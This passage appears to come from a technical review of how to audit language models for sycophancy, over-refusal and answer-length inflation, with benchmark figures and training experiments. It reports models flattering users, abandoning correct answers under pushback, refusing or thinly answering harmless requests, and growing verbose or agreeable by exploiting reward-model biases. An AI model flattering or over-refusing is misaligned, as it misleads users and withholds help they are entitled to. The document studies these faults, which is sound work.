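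Another problem is that Yang and colleagues leave out evasive answers, which take no clear position. If a model agrees with the user 30 times in 100, disagrees 10 times and evades 60 times, its flattery score is 75 per cent without the evasive answers and 30 per cent with them. A model that learned to evade political questions could therefore appear to have become much more flattering. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) uses three labels, for agreeing with the user's premise, disputing it and doing neither, and reporting all three rates avoids the problem.

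The second kind of test measures whether a model changes its answer when challenged. In SycEval, by Fanous and colleagues (2025), the model answers a mathematical or medical question and then receives a rebuttal. The first level of rebuttal is a plain contradiction, and the next three add, in turn, a claim of expertise, an argument and an invented citation. A judge compares the model's answers before and after the rebuttal with a reference answer.

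SycEval's overall rate counts any change of answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, as flattery. According to *PARROT* (2025), the rate was close to 58 per cent, and most of the changes were from wrong to right. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this treats caving in without new evidence the same as correcting a mistake after a valid challenge. The overall rate also depends on how often a model is wrong initially, since a weak model has more mistakes to correct.

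Yang and colleagues therefore count only changes from right to wrong, which is a clear improvement. But a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score of zero, even though it would frustrate users by rejecting valid corrections. An auditor also needs to measure the percentage of valid corrections that the model accepts. A change from right to wrong can also be reasonable if the first answer was a lucky guess, so it helps to use only questions that the model answers correctly several times in a row.

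*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) suggests a further check. Models often defer to a user's rebuttal in conversation, but are better at picking the right answer when they see both answers side by side. If a model prefers its original answer in the side-by-side comparison but abandons it in conversation, it probably gave way because the user objected, not because the content of the rebuttal persuaded it.

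The third kind of test, validation in personal advice, is meant to detect a model that gets every fact right but praises a user's terrible plan, which neither of the first two tests covers. *ELEPHANT* (2025), by Cheng and colleagues, defines social flattery using the sociological idea of face, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A model can protect the user's face by affirming what they did or by avoiding any correction. The current version scores four behaviours: validating the user's feelings or conduct, giving indirect guidance, accepting the user's framing of the situation, and taking the user's side in a moral conflict, whichever side that is.

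The data include 3,027 open-ended requests for advice and 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum on bad behaviour, all by people whom other users judged to be at fault. The benchmark compares models' answers with people's answers to the same requests. This helps because some validation is just good manners, but it makes the result depend on who those people were. Reddit commenters, for example, may be blunter than a friend or a counsellor. A kind answer could also count as validation even if it told the user they were wrong.

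The moral test has a better control. For 1,591 posts, the researchers wrote a second version from the other party's point of view and asked the model for a verdict on both versions. A model that absolves both people has contradicted itself. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) considers this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, which makes sense because it can be detected without deciding who was really at fault.

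The three formats can give different results. PARROT cites Syco-bench, a set of four flattery tests, as having found correlations below 0.3 between the tests. In Yang and colleagues' results, OLMo 3 had the highest score on SycEval and ELEPHANT and tied for the highest on the opinion test, while the order of the other two models depended on the format. Three models are too few to show much about rankings in general. Disagreement about changes over training is a bigger problem for an auditor. Between SFT and the final version of Tülu 3, agreement with opinions rose by 8.7 points, right-to-wrong changes fell by 5.2 points, and social flattery barely moved. Depending on the test, the later stages could therefore appear to have made Tülu 3 more flattering, less flattering or neither.

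An auditor should name the behaviour measured, such as agreeing with political opinions, rather than report a single flattery score. The auditor should also record whether they used a consumer interface or the API, the route software uses to call a model, because social flattery differs between the two.

### Refusals

Tests for over-refusal use harmless requests that look dangerous. XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues (2024), contains ten types of them, along with unsafe requests for contrast. OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues (2025), is larger and reports the percentage of such requests that a model refuses. *Beyond Over-Refusal*, by Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), extends XSTest's ten types to twelve, with 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts. Many of the unsafe prompts differ from a safe one only in the detail that matters, such as how to strangle a person instead of a tangled mess of Christmas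 lights.

The refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. Yuan and colleagues labelled the answers by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Partial refusals include answers that begin by declining and then help. DeepSeek-R1 fully refused 1.2 per cent of the safe prompts and partially refused another 2.7 per cent, so its rate more than triples if partial refusals count. But some partial refusals aren't excessively cautious, such as answers in which the model says it doesn't know Harry Potter's passport number.

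A model can also give little help without refusing. *Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a checklist of the harmless information a user needed, about 18 items per request. The 398 requests look harmful but have an innocent purpose. In one, a marketing student asks how to impersonate a celebrity on Instagram. In their first answers, GPT-OSS-120B covered 10.5 per cent of the checklist and GPT-5-mini 37.6 per cent, although a judge rated the two about equally harmless. When the request included the innocent purpose, the figures rose to 25.2 and 72.1 per cent. The models therefore had at least some of the missing information but left it out of their first answers. Counting only refusals would miss most of these omissions.

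Models can also refuse one wording of a request and accept another, as Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) found in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*. They took 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal tests, generated five paraphrases of each and kept those that passed automatic checks, which left about 10,000 prompts. They matched each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model had accepted, then used data such as token probabilities to score how differently the model had processed the refused and accepted wordings. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B each refused about 4.7 per cent of all prompts, but 41 per cent of Mistral's refusals scored above the threshold for confusion, against 0.4 per cent of Qwen's.

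The exact figures warrant some caution because the check on meaning was lenient, so some paraphrases may have asked for something slightly different. The researchers also put a safety instruction around every prompt, and they identified refusals by phrases such as "can't" and "sorry", which also occur in helpful answers. An auditor who sees only text can't calculate the confusion score, but can borrow the design by making each request in several wordings and counting how often the model's decision changes. If a model helps someone "stop" a frozen process but refuses to help them "kill" it, the fault is probably in what the model treats as dangerous rather than in how much weight it gives to safety.

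### A stricter threshold or worse discrimination

A refusal rate on harmless requests means little without the rate on harmful ones. Consider three invented models:

| Model | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| B | 97.7% | 28% | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 90% | 28% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

B and C refuse equally many harmless requests, and an over-refusal benchmark would give them the same score. The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a standard way of separating how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. It assumes that every request produces some level of suspicion, and that the model refuses if the level exceeds a threshold. Suspicion follows a bell curve for harmless requests and another, further up the scale, for harmful ones. If both curves have the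 same width, the distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = z(\text{harmful refusal rate}) - z(\text{harmless refusal rate})$$

where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For A, that is 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.6. The threshold in the table is measured from the centre of the harmless curve.

A and B are equally good at telling harmful from harmless requests. B is stricter because it has a lower threshold for refusing, so it refuses more harmful requests. A heavier weight on safety could cause this. In the log-odds terms of the earlier worked examples, suppose that a heavier safety term adds the same amount to the reward for refusing any request, enough to raise A's refusal rate on harmless requests from 10 to 28 per cent. Its refusal rate on harmful requests then rises from 90 to about 97 per cent, very close to B's.

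C also refuses 28 per cent of harmless requests, but it refuses no more harmful ones than A does. Its two curves overlap more. A heavier safety weight alone should have raised both rates, so something must also have made C worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, such as a safety scorer that reacts to alarming words, poor examples in SFT, or a less capable base model.

Yuan and colleagues used their unsafe prompts only as a check, but d′ can also be calculated from their results. DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9 per cent of safe prompts and 81.3 per cent of unsafe ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.6. Qwen2-VL refused 90.85 per cent of unsafe prompts, but the paper is inconsistent about its refusal rate on safe ones. The text gives 57.2 per cent, which matches the figure for role-play prompts alone, while the totals across all twelve prompt types give 27.4 per cent. The lower rate gives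 a d′ of 1.9 and the higher one 1.2. Either way, Qwen2-VL was stricter than DeepSeek-R1 and worse at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, so a heavier safety weight would explain only part of its behaviour.

An auditor needs a fair number of prompts to make this distinction. With 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests per model, the standard error on the difference in d′ between A and C is about 0.3. The real difference is 0.7, so it would only just stand out from chance. d′ also depends on how hard the prompts are, so it is comparable between models only if they all receive the same ones.

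### Automated judges

Reading thousands of answers by hand is impractical, so most of these tests use another language model as the judge. Dubois and colleagues measured a bias toward longer answers in such judges. Borisov and colleagues cite experiments by Chiang and Lee (2024) that used questions containing their own answers. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer even when it was wrong and the shorter one was right. Checking a judge against people doesn't necessarily remove the bias, because people may share it. AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncorrected for that reason.

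Judging whether an answer flatters is a narrower task than judging its quality, and errors can be easier to correct. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) notes that human annotations validated ELEPHANT's automated scorers. But even an accurate judge distorts the rates. Suppose it catches 90 per cent of flattering answers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of plain ones. A model that flatters in 10 per cent of its answers will then appear to do so in 18 per cent, and one that flatters in 40 per cent will appear to do so in 42. The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 24. An auditor who knows the judge's error rates can calculate the true rates from the measured ones.

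Errors that depend on the style of an answer distort comparisons between models more. Suppose the same judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of short plain answers and 15 per cent of long ones. If two models both flatter 20 per cent of the time, the one that writes short plain answers scores 22 per cent and the one that writes long answers scores 30 per cent. To detect this bias, the auditor has to label some answers from each model by hand, because an average error rate across all models would hide the difference.

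Changing the judge can also change the score. The original SycEval used GPT-4o to grade answers, while Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 mini and had GPT-5.5 write the rebuttals. Yang and colleagues' results are comparable with one another, but not necessarily with the original SycEval results. An auditor who tracks a model over several years should keep the old answers and grade them again whenever the judge changes.

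The link that Lamparth and colleagues found between length and flattery in answers to Reddit posts may also depend on the judge. A language model decided which answers endorsed the poster, and those were 124.5 characters shorter than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 108.9 to 140.0). For the simple verdicts, which need far less interpretation, the difference was only 15 characters, and the interval just included zero.

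This link has two possible explanations, and the results don't settle which is right. Models may need more words to tell someone they were wrong, in which case the link is real but exists only in written-out advice. Or the judge may be less likely to see an endorsement in a long answer full of qualifications, in which case part of the link comes from the judge. Either way, shortening a model's answers could raise its measured flattery. An auditor who compares two versions of a model should therefore report flattery with and without an adjustment for length, and add a test in which the model gives only a verdict, such as ELEPHANT's paired posts.

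## Training experiments on answer length

An auditor can establish that a model's answers are too long, but finding out why requires training a model several times, changing one part of the training each time, and checking whether the length changes too. Early experiments of this kind support the common view that long answers come from a preference reward. Later experiments show that answers can also grow under a reward that takes no account of length.

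### Reward models that favour long answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama-7B, an early Meta model, using three datasets of compared answers. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the comparisons came from users' votes on answers to technical questions at Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in a conversation, one of them after an instruction to be unhelpful. For each dataset, they trained a reward model on the comparisons, then used it to train the chat model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at the time. Answers got longer in all three cases.

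| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The third row comes from sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward before and after training within each band. On WebGPT the overall reward rose by 0.82 points, but within the bands it rose by only 0.02, about 2 per cent of the total. Nearly all the improvement came from answers moving into longer bands, where the reward model already gave higher scores. The 2 per cent is a rough figure because few answers from before and after training fell into the same band. Tripling β from 0.04 to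 0.12 kept the lengths closer together, and the share was then 15 per cent. Stack may look better partly because its starting answers were already near the length limit and had little room to grow.

The last row comes from a run in which they threw the reward model away. The reward was simply

$$1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when an answer's length $|y|$ hits a target $L$, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. A panel of automated judges liked the resulting models about as much as the ones trained on human or synthetic preferences.

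To test whether the judges simply liked long answers, the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens, against 118 for the model trained on length, yet they won only 48 per cent of comparisons. So on WebGPT, and on RLCD too, the training changed the answers in some way besides making them longer. Singhal and colleagues suspect this is because the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, which is improbable under the starting model, so the model has to lengthen its answers with plausible detail. On Stack, however, the longest of eight won 57 per cent of comparisons, so the judges' preference for length could account for the whole gain there.

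The raters had only a mild preference for length. They chose the longer answer 55.7 per cent of the time on WebGPT, 59.6 on Stack and 63.1 on RLCD. Optimisation can greatly amplify even the WebGPT preference. By the preference formula, a 55.7 per cent majority corresponds to a reward gap of 0.23 points. With β at 0.04, the optimal model would multiply the longer answer's probability relative to the shorter one's by about 300.

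The reward models also exaggerated the preference for longer answers. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the reward models' training, during which the models gave similar scores to both answers in most comparisons. When the scores clearly differed, the longer answer usually scored higher, whether or not it was the one labelled as better.

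If the reward model causes the long answers, changing it should affect length more reliably than changing the algorithm does. Tripling β cut the mean on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, but on Stack it went only from 257 to 250, and on RLCD it rose slightly. Every PPO variant that raised the reward still produced longer answers than the starting model. The researchers then rebalanced the comparisons, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, and trained new reward models. On Stack, answers shrank to 148 tokens, below the starting model's 203, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57 per cent of the time. Because the algorithm hadn't changed, this is strong evidence that the reward model was responsible. Rebalancing worked only on Stack, though. The rebalanced WebGPT reward model predicted people's choices barely better than chance, and the RLCD one's scores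 still had a correlation of 0.62 with length.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a cleaner version of the same test. The researchers had different reward models pick the better answer in each of 8,000 pairs, then ran DPO with identical settings on each set of labels. Labels from a reward model corrected for length produced less wordy chat models, with no loss of quality by the researchers' measures. Since only the labels differed, the reward models must have caused the difference.

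Zhao and colleagues also found that reward rose steadily with length among short answers, flattened out among longer ones, and sometimes dipped among the longest. A biased reward model would therefore strongly encourage longer answers from a terse model but have little effect on a wordy one. The reward model may still be biased even if answers stop getting longer from one version of the model to the next.

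### A doubling of length on Qwen3-8B

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, saw the same growth in a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that draws several answers to each prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

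Here $R_i$ is an answer's reward and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. The prompts came from real user conversations, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading public reward model, scored the answers.

| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Mean tokens | AlpacaEval score | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
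| Ordinary GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with rescaled reward | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark with an automated judge, ordinary GRPO doubled answer length. Training with the rescaled reward left length almost unchanged and gave a slightly higher score, even though the judge's scores aren't corrected for length. The extra 1,165 tokens from ordinary GRPO evidently weren't needed for the improvement. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO lowered the length-controlled AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9 while answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens.

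The rescaling multiplies each reward by

$$\frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\ell$ is the answer's length and $\bar{\ell}$ the group's average. In the chat experiments α was only 0.00133, so an answer of twice the average length lost about 0.13 per cent of its reward compared with an average one. It seems odd that so small a penalty could halve the final length. A likely explanation is the scale of the other rewards. Li and colleagues squeezed the reward model's scores into the range from 0 to 1, using an S-shaped function of how far an answer beat a reference answer. If one answer beats the reference by 7 points and another by 8 (invented figures), the squeezed rewards differ by only 0.0006, less than half the cost of doubling the length. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies whatever small differences remain. The course of training fits this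 account, as length first rose and later fell. Even a developer who published the value of α would have told outsiders very little about how much length mattered.

Li and colleagues attribute the doubling to a reward model that favours verbosity. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because a length penalty would keep answers shorter whatever was making them longer. Tests of the reward model also complicate their explanation. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one Li and colleagues used, on school mathematics problems. They paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171, then padded the correct answer to about 477 words and checked whether each model preferred it. An older model chose correct answers no better than chance at ordinary lengths but strongly favoured them once they were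 padded. Several of the four newer models penalised the padding instead. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

In open-ended chat, unlike padded arithmetic, a longer answer can contain more examples, caveats and structure. The reward model may have given higher scores for those features and not for length itself. Answers would then grow, by the covariance theorem, because the rewarded features take up space. An auditor who counted tokens would see the same doubling whether the reward was for length or for those features.

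### Growth without a reward for length

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers, without a reward model. They used mathematics problems with known solutions, based the reward only on whether the final answer was correct, and applied no KL penalty. On MATH500, the mean length rose from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens while accuracy stayed at 92.1 per cent. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, length fell from 13,213 to 11,079 tokens and accuracy rose from 52.4 to 57.1 per cent. The fall in length may have come from a limit of 16,384 tokens during training, which cut off the longest attempts before they could receive any reward.

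Li and colleagues argue that the growth occurs because longer working slightly raises the chance of a correct result, and training reinforces even a slight gain. On MATH500, there was no gain. However, these counts include the working, which a chat product may hide, and longer working need not mean a longer visible answer. Kadam (2026), who reviewed research on AI-written code in *Beyond Passing Tests*, knows of no direct measurement of whether wordy reasoning leads to wordy code.

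The arithmetic of GRPO can also lengthen answers. Kadam credits Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, with identifying this bias, which affects wrong answers most. In its original form, GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer, so every token gets a weight of

$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}$$

Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, gets it right twice, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The group's mean is 0.25 and its standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A wrong answer of 200 tokens and a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens have the same advantage, but dividing by length gives each token a weight of −0.0029 in the short answer and −0.00058 in the long one. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer only a fifth as strongly, and over many updates the model's wrong answers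 gradually get longer.

Correct answers have the opposite effect. Training reinforces each token in a correct 200-token answer five times as strongly as each token in a correct 1,000-token answer, so it favours short answers when the model succeeds. Average length therefore depends on how often the model fails. On problems it mostly gets wrong, its answers are likely to get longer, even though the reward has no term for length. Dividing by the same constant for every answer removes the bias. Li and colleagues' formula for GRPO does not divide by answer length, so if their code matches it, the doubling on Qwen3-8B has some other cause.

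DPO can also make answers much longer. Park and colleagues found that output length doubled both in their dialogue models and in models they trained to summarise Reddit posts. The preferred summaries in the training data averaged 37.9 tokens and the rejected ones 35.2, a difference far too small for the doubling to seem like faithful imitation of the raters' preferences. They link the excess length to extrapolation beyond the data. DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, without new ratings of what the model writes as it trains, so once its summaries are longer than any in the set, there are no comparisons to show that they're too long.

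Another cause may be that DPO scores an answer by a log-ratio of probabilities, which is a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, the log-ratio rises by 1 for a 100-token answer and by 2 for a 200-token answer, before multiplication by β. A slight tendency for preferred answers to be longer can therefore have a disproportionate effect. Zhao and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues (2024), who normalise per token to correct for this.

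Park and colleagues also show that answer length is a poor measure of how far training has moved a model from its starting point. Their length penalty gives more weight to pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. With the penalty and a β of 0.05, answers were about as long as those from ordinary DPO with a β of 0.5, but the penalised models had moved significantly further from their starting point. GPT-4, as judge, also preferred their answers more often, by close to 20 per cent on dialogue and 15 per cent on summaries. Across all the runs, length was only weakly related to KL divergence, the measure of distance from the starting point.

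Finally, Zhang and colleagues found that a model may write more because it doesn't know the answer. A model that can't recall a date may give the background, list possible dates and add a caution about sources. Two models with identical rewards could therefore differ in length if one knows less. An auditor can't easily distinguish this effect from the GRPO bias, because both make wrong answers longer than right ones.

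### Shorter answers from a worse model

Lamparth and colleagues tested the effect of penalising length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against the same Skywork reward model and subtracted λ points for every hundred tokens. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran the training four times at each value, for 600 steps, with β at 0.02.

| | No penalty | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
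| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Match between confidence and correctness (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row is the chance that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that its stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. TriviaQA asks general knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words. There was no change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and no statistically significant change in how often the model gave in to a user's pushback.

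In the control runs, which had no penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed the same as before training, so the damage came from the penalty and not from reinforcement learning in general.

A plausible explanation for the rise in confidence is that hedging takes words. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers, and the accuracy of their five reward models, Skywork's included, fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. A hedge therefore lowers the reward model's score and also adds tokens, which the length penalty counts against the answer. This explanation remains an inference, because Lamparth and colleagues didn't repeat the training with a reward model that tolerates hedging. A model can also be blunt and still get trivia right, so the explanation doesn't account for the 15-point fall in accuracy, which is much more serious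 than the 0.04 rise in confidence.

An auditor who measured only length and flattery would have found shorter answers and no clear change in flattery, so the model would have appeared to improve. The theorems on relocated biases allow for this outcome. A simpler possible explanation is that the length penalty, which is itself a reward term, dominated the others. At the heaviest setting, it deducted 8 points for a hundred extra tokens, so brevity may have outweighed accuracy. Short answers, like long ones, can be a sign that the developer pushed one reward term too far.

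Li and colleagues found much the same when they subtracted length penalties from the reward instead of multiplying. At every strength they tried, answers shrank quickly and the task reward fell. One published method cut a model's answers on MATH500 to 1,265 tokens, compared with 5,788 for ordinary GRPO, but accuracy was only 60.5 per cent, compared with 87.2 per cent. On the harder AIME problems, the same model still wrote 10,412 tokens. The method measures each answer's excess length in standard deviations of its group. Attempts at an easy problem are all about equally long, so a few extra tokens count as a large excess, while attempts at a hard problem vary so much that long ones receive little penalty. The model's average length would not have shown that it was far too brief on easy problems and still long-winded on hard ones.

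### Telling a biased reward model from an artefact

The experiments point to several observations that would help to distinguish a reward model with a taste for length from the GRPO bias.

| Observation | If the reward model favours length | If GRPO's division by length is the cause | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for a plain and a padded version of one answer | Padded version scores higher | No difference | Anyone with the reward model |
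| Best of eight starting-model answers, by reward | Longer than average | About average | Anyone with the reward model and the starting model |
| Retraining on length-neutral labels | Growth shrinks | Growth continues | The developer |
| Retraining with a constant divisor | Growth continues | Growth shrinks | The developer |
| Length of right and wrong answers to the same question | Both too long | Wrong answers longer | An outside auditor |
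| Kind of task with the most padding | Open-ended chat | Tasks that a program can check | An outside auditor |

The first four tests are the most informative, because each isolates either the reward or the algorithm. Best-of-eight selection involves no training, so any extra length must come from the scores. Researchers could do these tests because they had trained the reward models themselves or used public ones. An outside auditor of a commercial chat model has neither the reward model nor the starting model. For a model trained with DPO, there may be no separate reward model to test, and training mixes the raters' bias with the algorithm's extrapolation in one step.

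The auditor can compare right and wrong answers using only prompts. The auditor asks each of several hundred factual questions 20 times and keeps those the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Lengths should be compared within each question, because hard questions can both need longer answers and produce more mistakes. If right answers average 90 words and wrong ones 150, when ten would be enough, the extra length of the wrong answers could come from either the GRPO bias or uncertainty. The auditor can then look at questions to which the model always gives the same wrong answer. If those answers are just as long, uncertainty is a less likely cause, although a model can repeat an answer without being sure of it.

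GRPO's division by length doesn't explain the 80 surplus words in the correct answers, because it favours shorter answers when the model is right. A length-biased reward model, DPO, wordy examples in SFT, or a system prompt that asks for thorough answers would each explain them. The auditor can rule out the system prompt if the developer sells access to the model without one, but choosing among the rest requires access to the training process.

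## Training experiments on flattery

The usual explanation for flattery is that people who compare answers favour the one that agrees with the user, a reward model learns this preference from their choices, and training against that reward model makes the chat model agree more often. Researchers have tested each step, and the results are more mixed than for answer length. They have also made models more flattering without using any reward.

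### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people prefer answers that agree with the user. It used hh-rlhf, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression using these labels correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices in 71.3 per cent of new pairs, about as accurate as a large reward model trained on the same data.

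Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. No feature shifted the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but an effect that small can still matter. A 56–44 majority corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24 points, about the same as the raters' preference for long answers on WebGPT, and training greatly amplified that preference.

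The regression doesn't distinguish flattery from justified agreement. If a user says that the Earth is round, raters ought to prefer an answer that agrees. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and score how much each answer agreed with it, from strong challenge to explicit validation. They analysed hh-rlhf and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, in which users vote on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment, in which annotators in five countries compare answers for a project on differences in values.

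| Percentage of comparisons | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5 | 28.4 | 15.8 |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9 | 19.8 | 14.3 |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Difference, invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

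The more agreeable answer won most comparisons that weren't ties, but often because the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that human comparisons don't broadly teach models to flatter. They note that ELEPHANT also found only small differences in social flattery between preferred and rejected answers.

The pressure could still matter, though. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the time in both hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, within the range of the length preferences that Singhal and colleagues saw training amplify. A reward model may also fail to distinguish justified agreement from unjustified agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a general link between agreement and reward, but they didn't train a model on the data to test this.

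The large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that bias is greater when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. However, the hh-rlhf raters also chose as if they had written the requests, and they only slightly preferred agreement on such claims. The two datasets also show opposite trends as the stakes of the user's claim rise from low to high. The overall difference grows from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but shrinks from 12.5 to 2.9 in hh-rlhf.

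### What reward models learn

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts stating 266 misconceptions and compared the reward model's scores for answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The flattering answer scored higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections, though less reliably on the harder misconceptions.

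The 95 per cent figure probably overstates the preference for flattery, because the flattering answers were full of details and the bare corrections gave none. The flattering answers were also unusually persuasive, since each was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated flattery more carefully. The study used 100 questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. A language model rewrote an answer to each question to make it more flattering, then rewrote the result to remove the flattery, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people compared each pair, and the majority chose the flattering version about half the time. Four public reward models chose it at a similar or slightly lower rate.

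These reward models favoured flattery as often as people did, but were poor at predicting when people would favour it. They disagreed with the human majority on 40.6 per cent of the pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin. Retraining them to penalise flattery raised the disagreement to 44.4 per cent, since they hadn't previously favoured it more than people did.

### Does a reward gap predict the change in behaviour?

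The covariance theorem implies that weak optimisation makes flattery more common if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues measured this gap on questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons. Agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and the share was similar for reward models of very different sizes.

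This share may be too high. The instruction to support the user could also produce a more encouraging or confident style, and the researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have scored that style higher. In 1,817 of their 8,339 prompts, the user suggests the correct answer. If the count includes those, some of the agreement was justified. In another prompt, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and it's hard to say what a correction would be.

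They then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by whether the gap favoured agreement or correction, had a different model answer them, and applied best-of-N sampling. As N increased, flattery rose on the prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on the others, as predicted. They used the same reward model to sort the prompts and select the answers, so the result mainly shows that a gap measured on answers written on request also applies to another model's ordinary answers. The result also describes two large groups of prompts, so it doesn't establish how often the gap correctly predicts behaviour on a single prompt.

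A version of the second model trained with PPO flattered more across the full set of prompts, even though the reward models favoured correction on most of them. This isn't a contradiction, because training has the greatest effect where the starting model is undecided. Suppose that agreement earns 1 point more than correction on 35 prompts in 100, where the starting model flatters 30 per cent of the time, and 1 point less on the other 65, where it flatters only 5 per cent of the time. With β at 1, flattery rises to 54 per cent on the first group and falls to 2 per cent on the second. Overall it rises from 14 to 20 per cent. (These numbers are invented.)

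Sharma and colleagues found less consistent results with the Claude 2 reward model. They measured three kinds of flattery: praising an argument more when the user likes it, changing a factual answer to suit the user's belief, and repeating the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. When they used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model, changed factual answers and repeated mistakes became less common. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased praise and repeated mistakes became more common.

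Repeating the user's mistake became less common in one case and more common in the other, even though both used the same reward model. The starting model, the prompts and the optimisation method all differed, and any of them could explain the difference. An auditor who knew how the reward model scored every answer could not have predicted the direction of the change from those scores alone.

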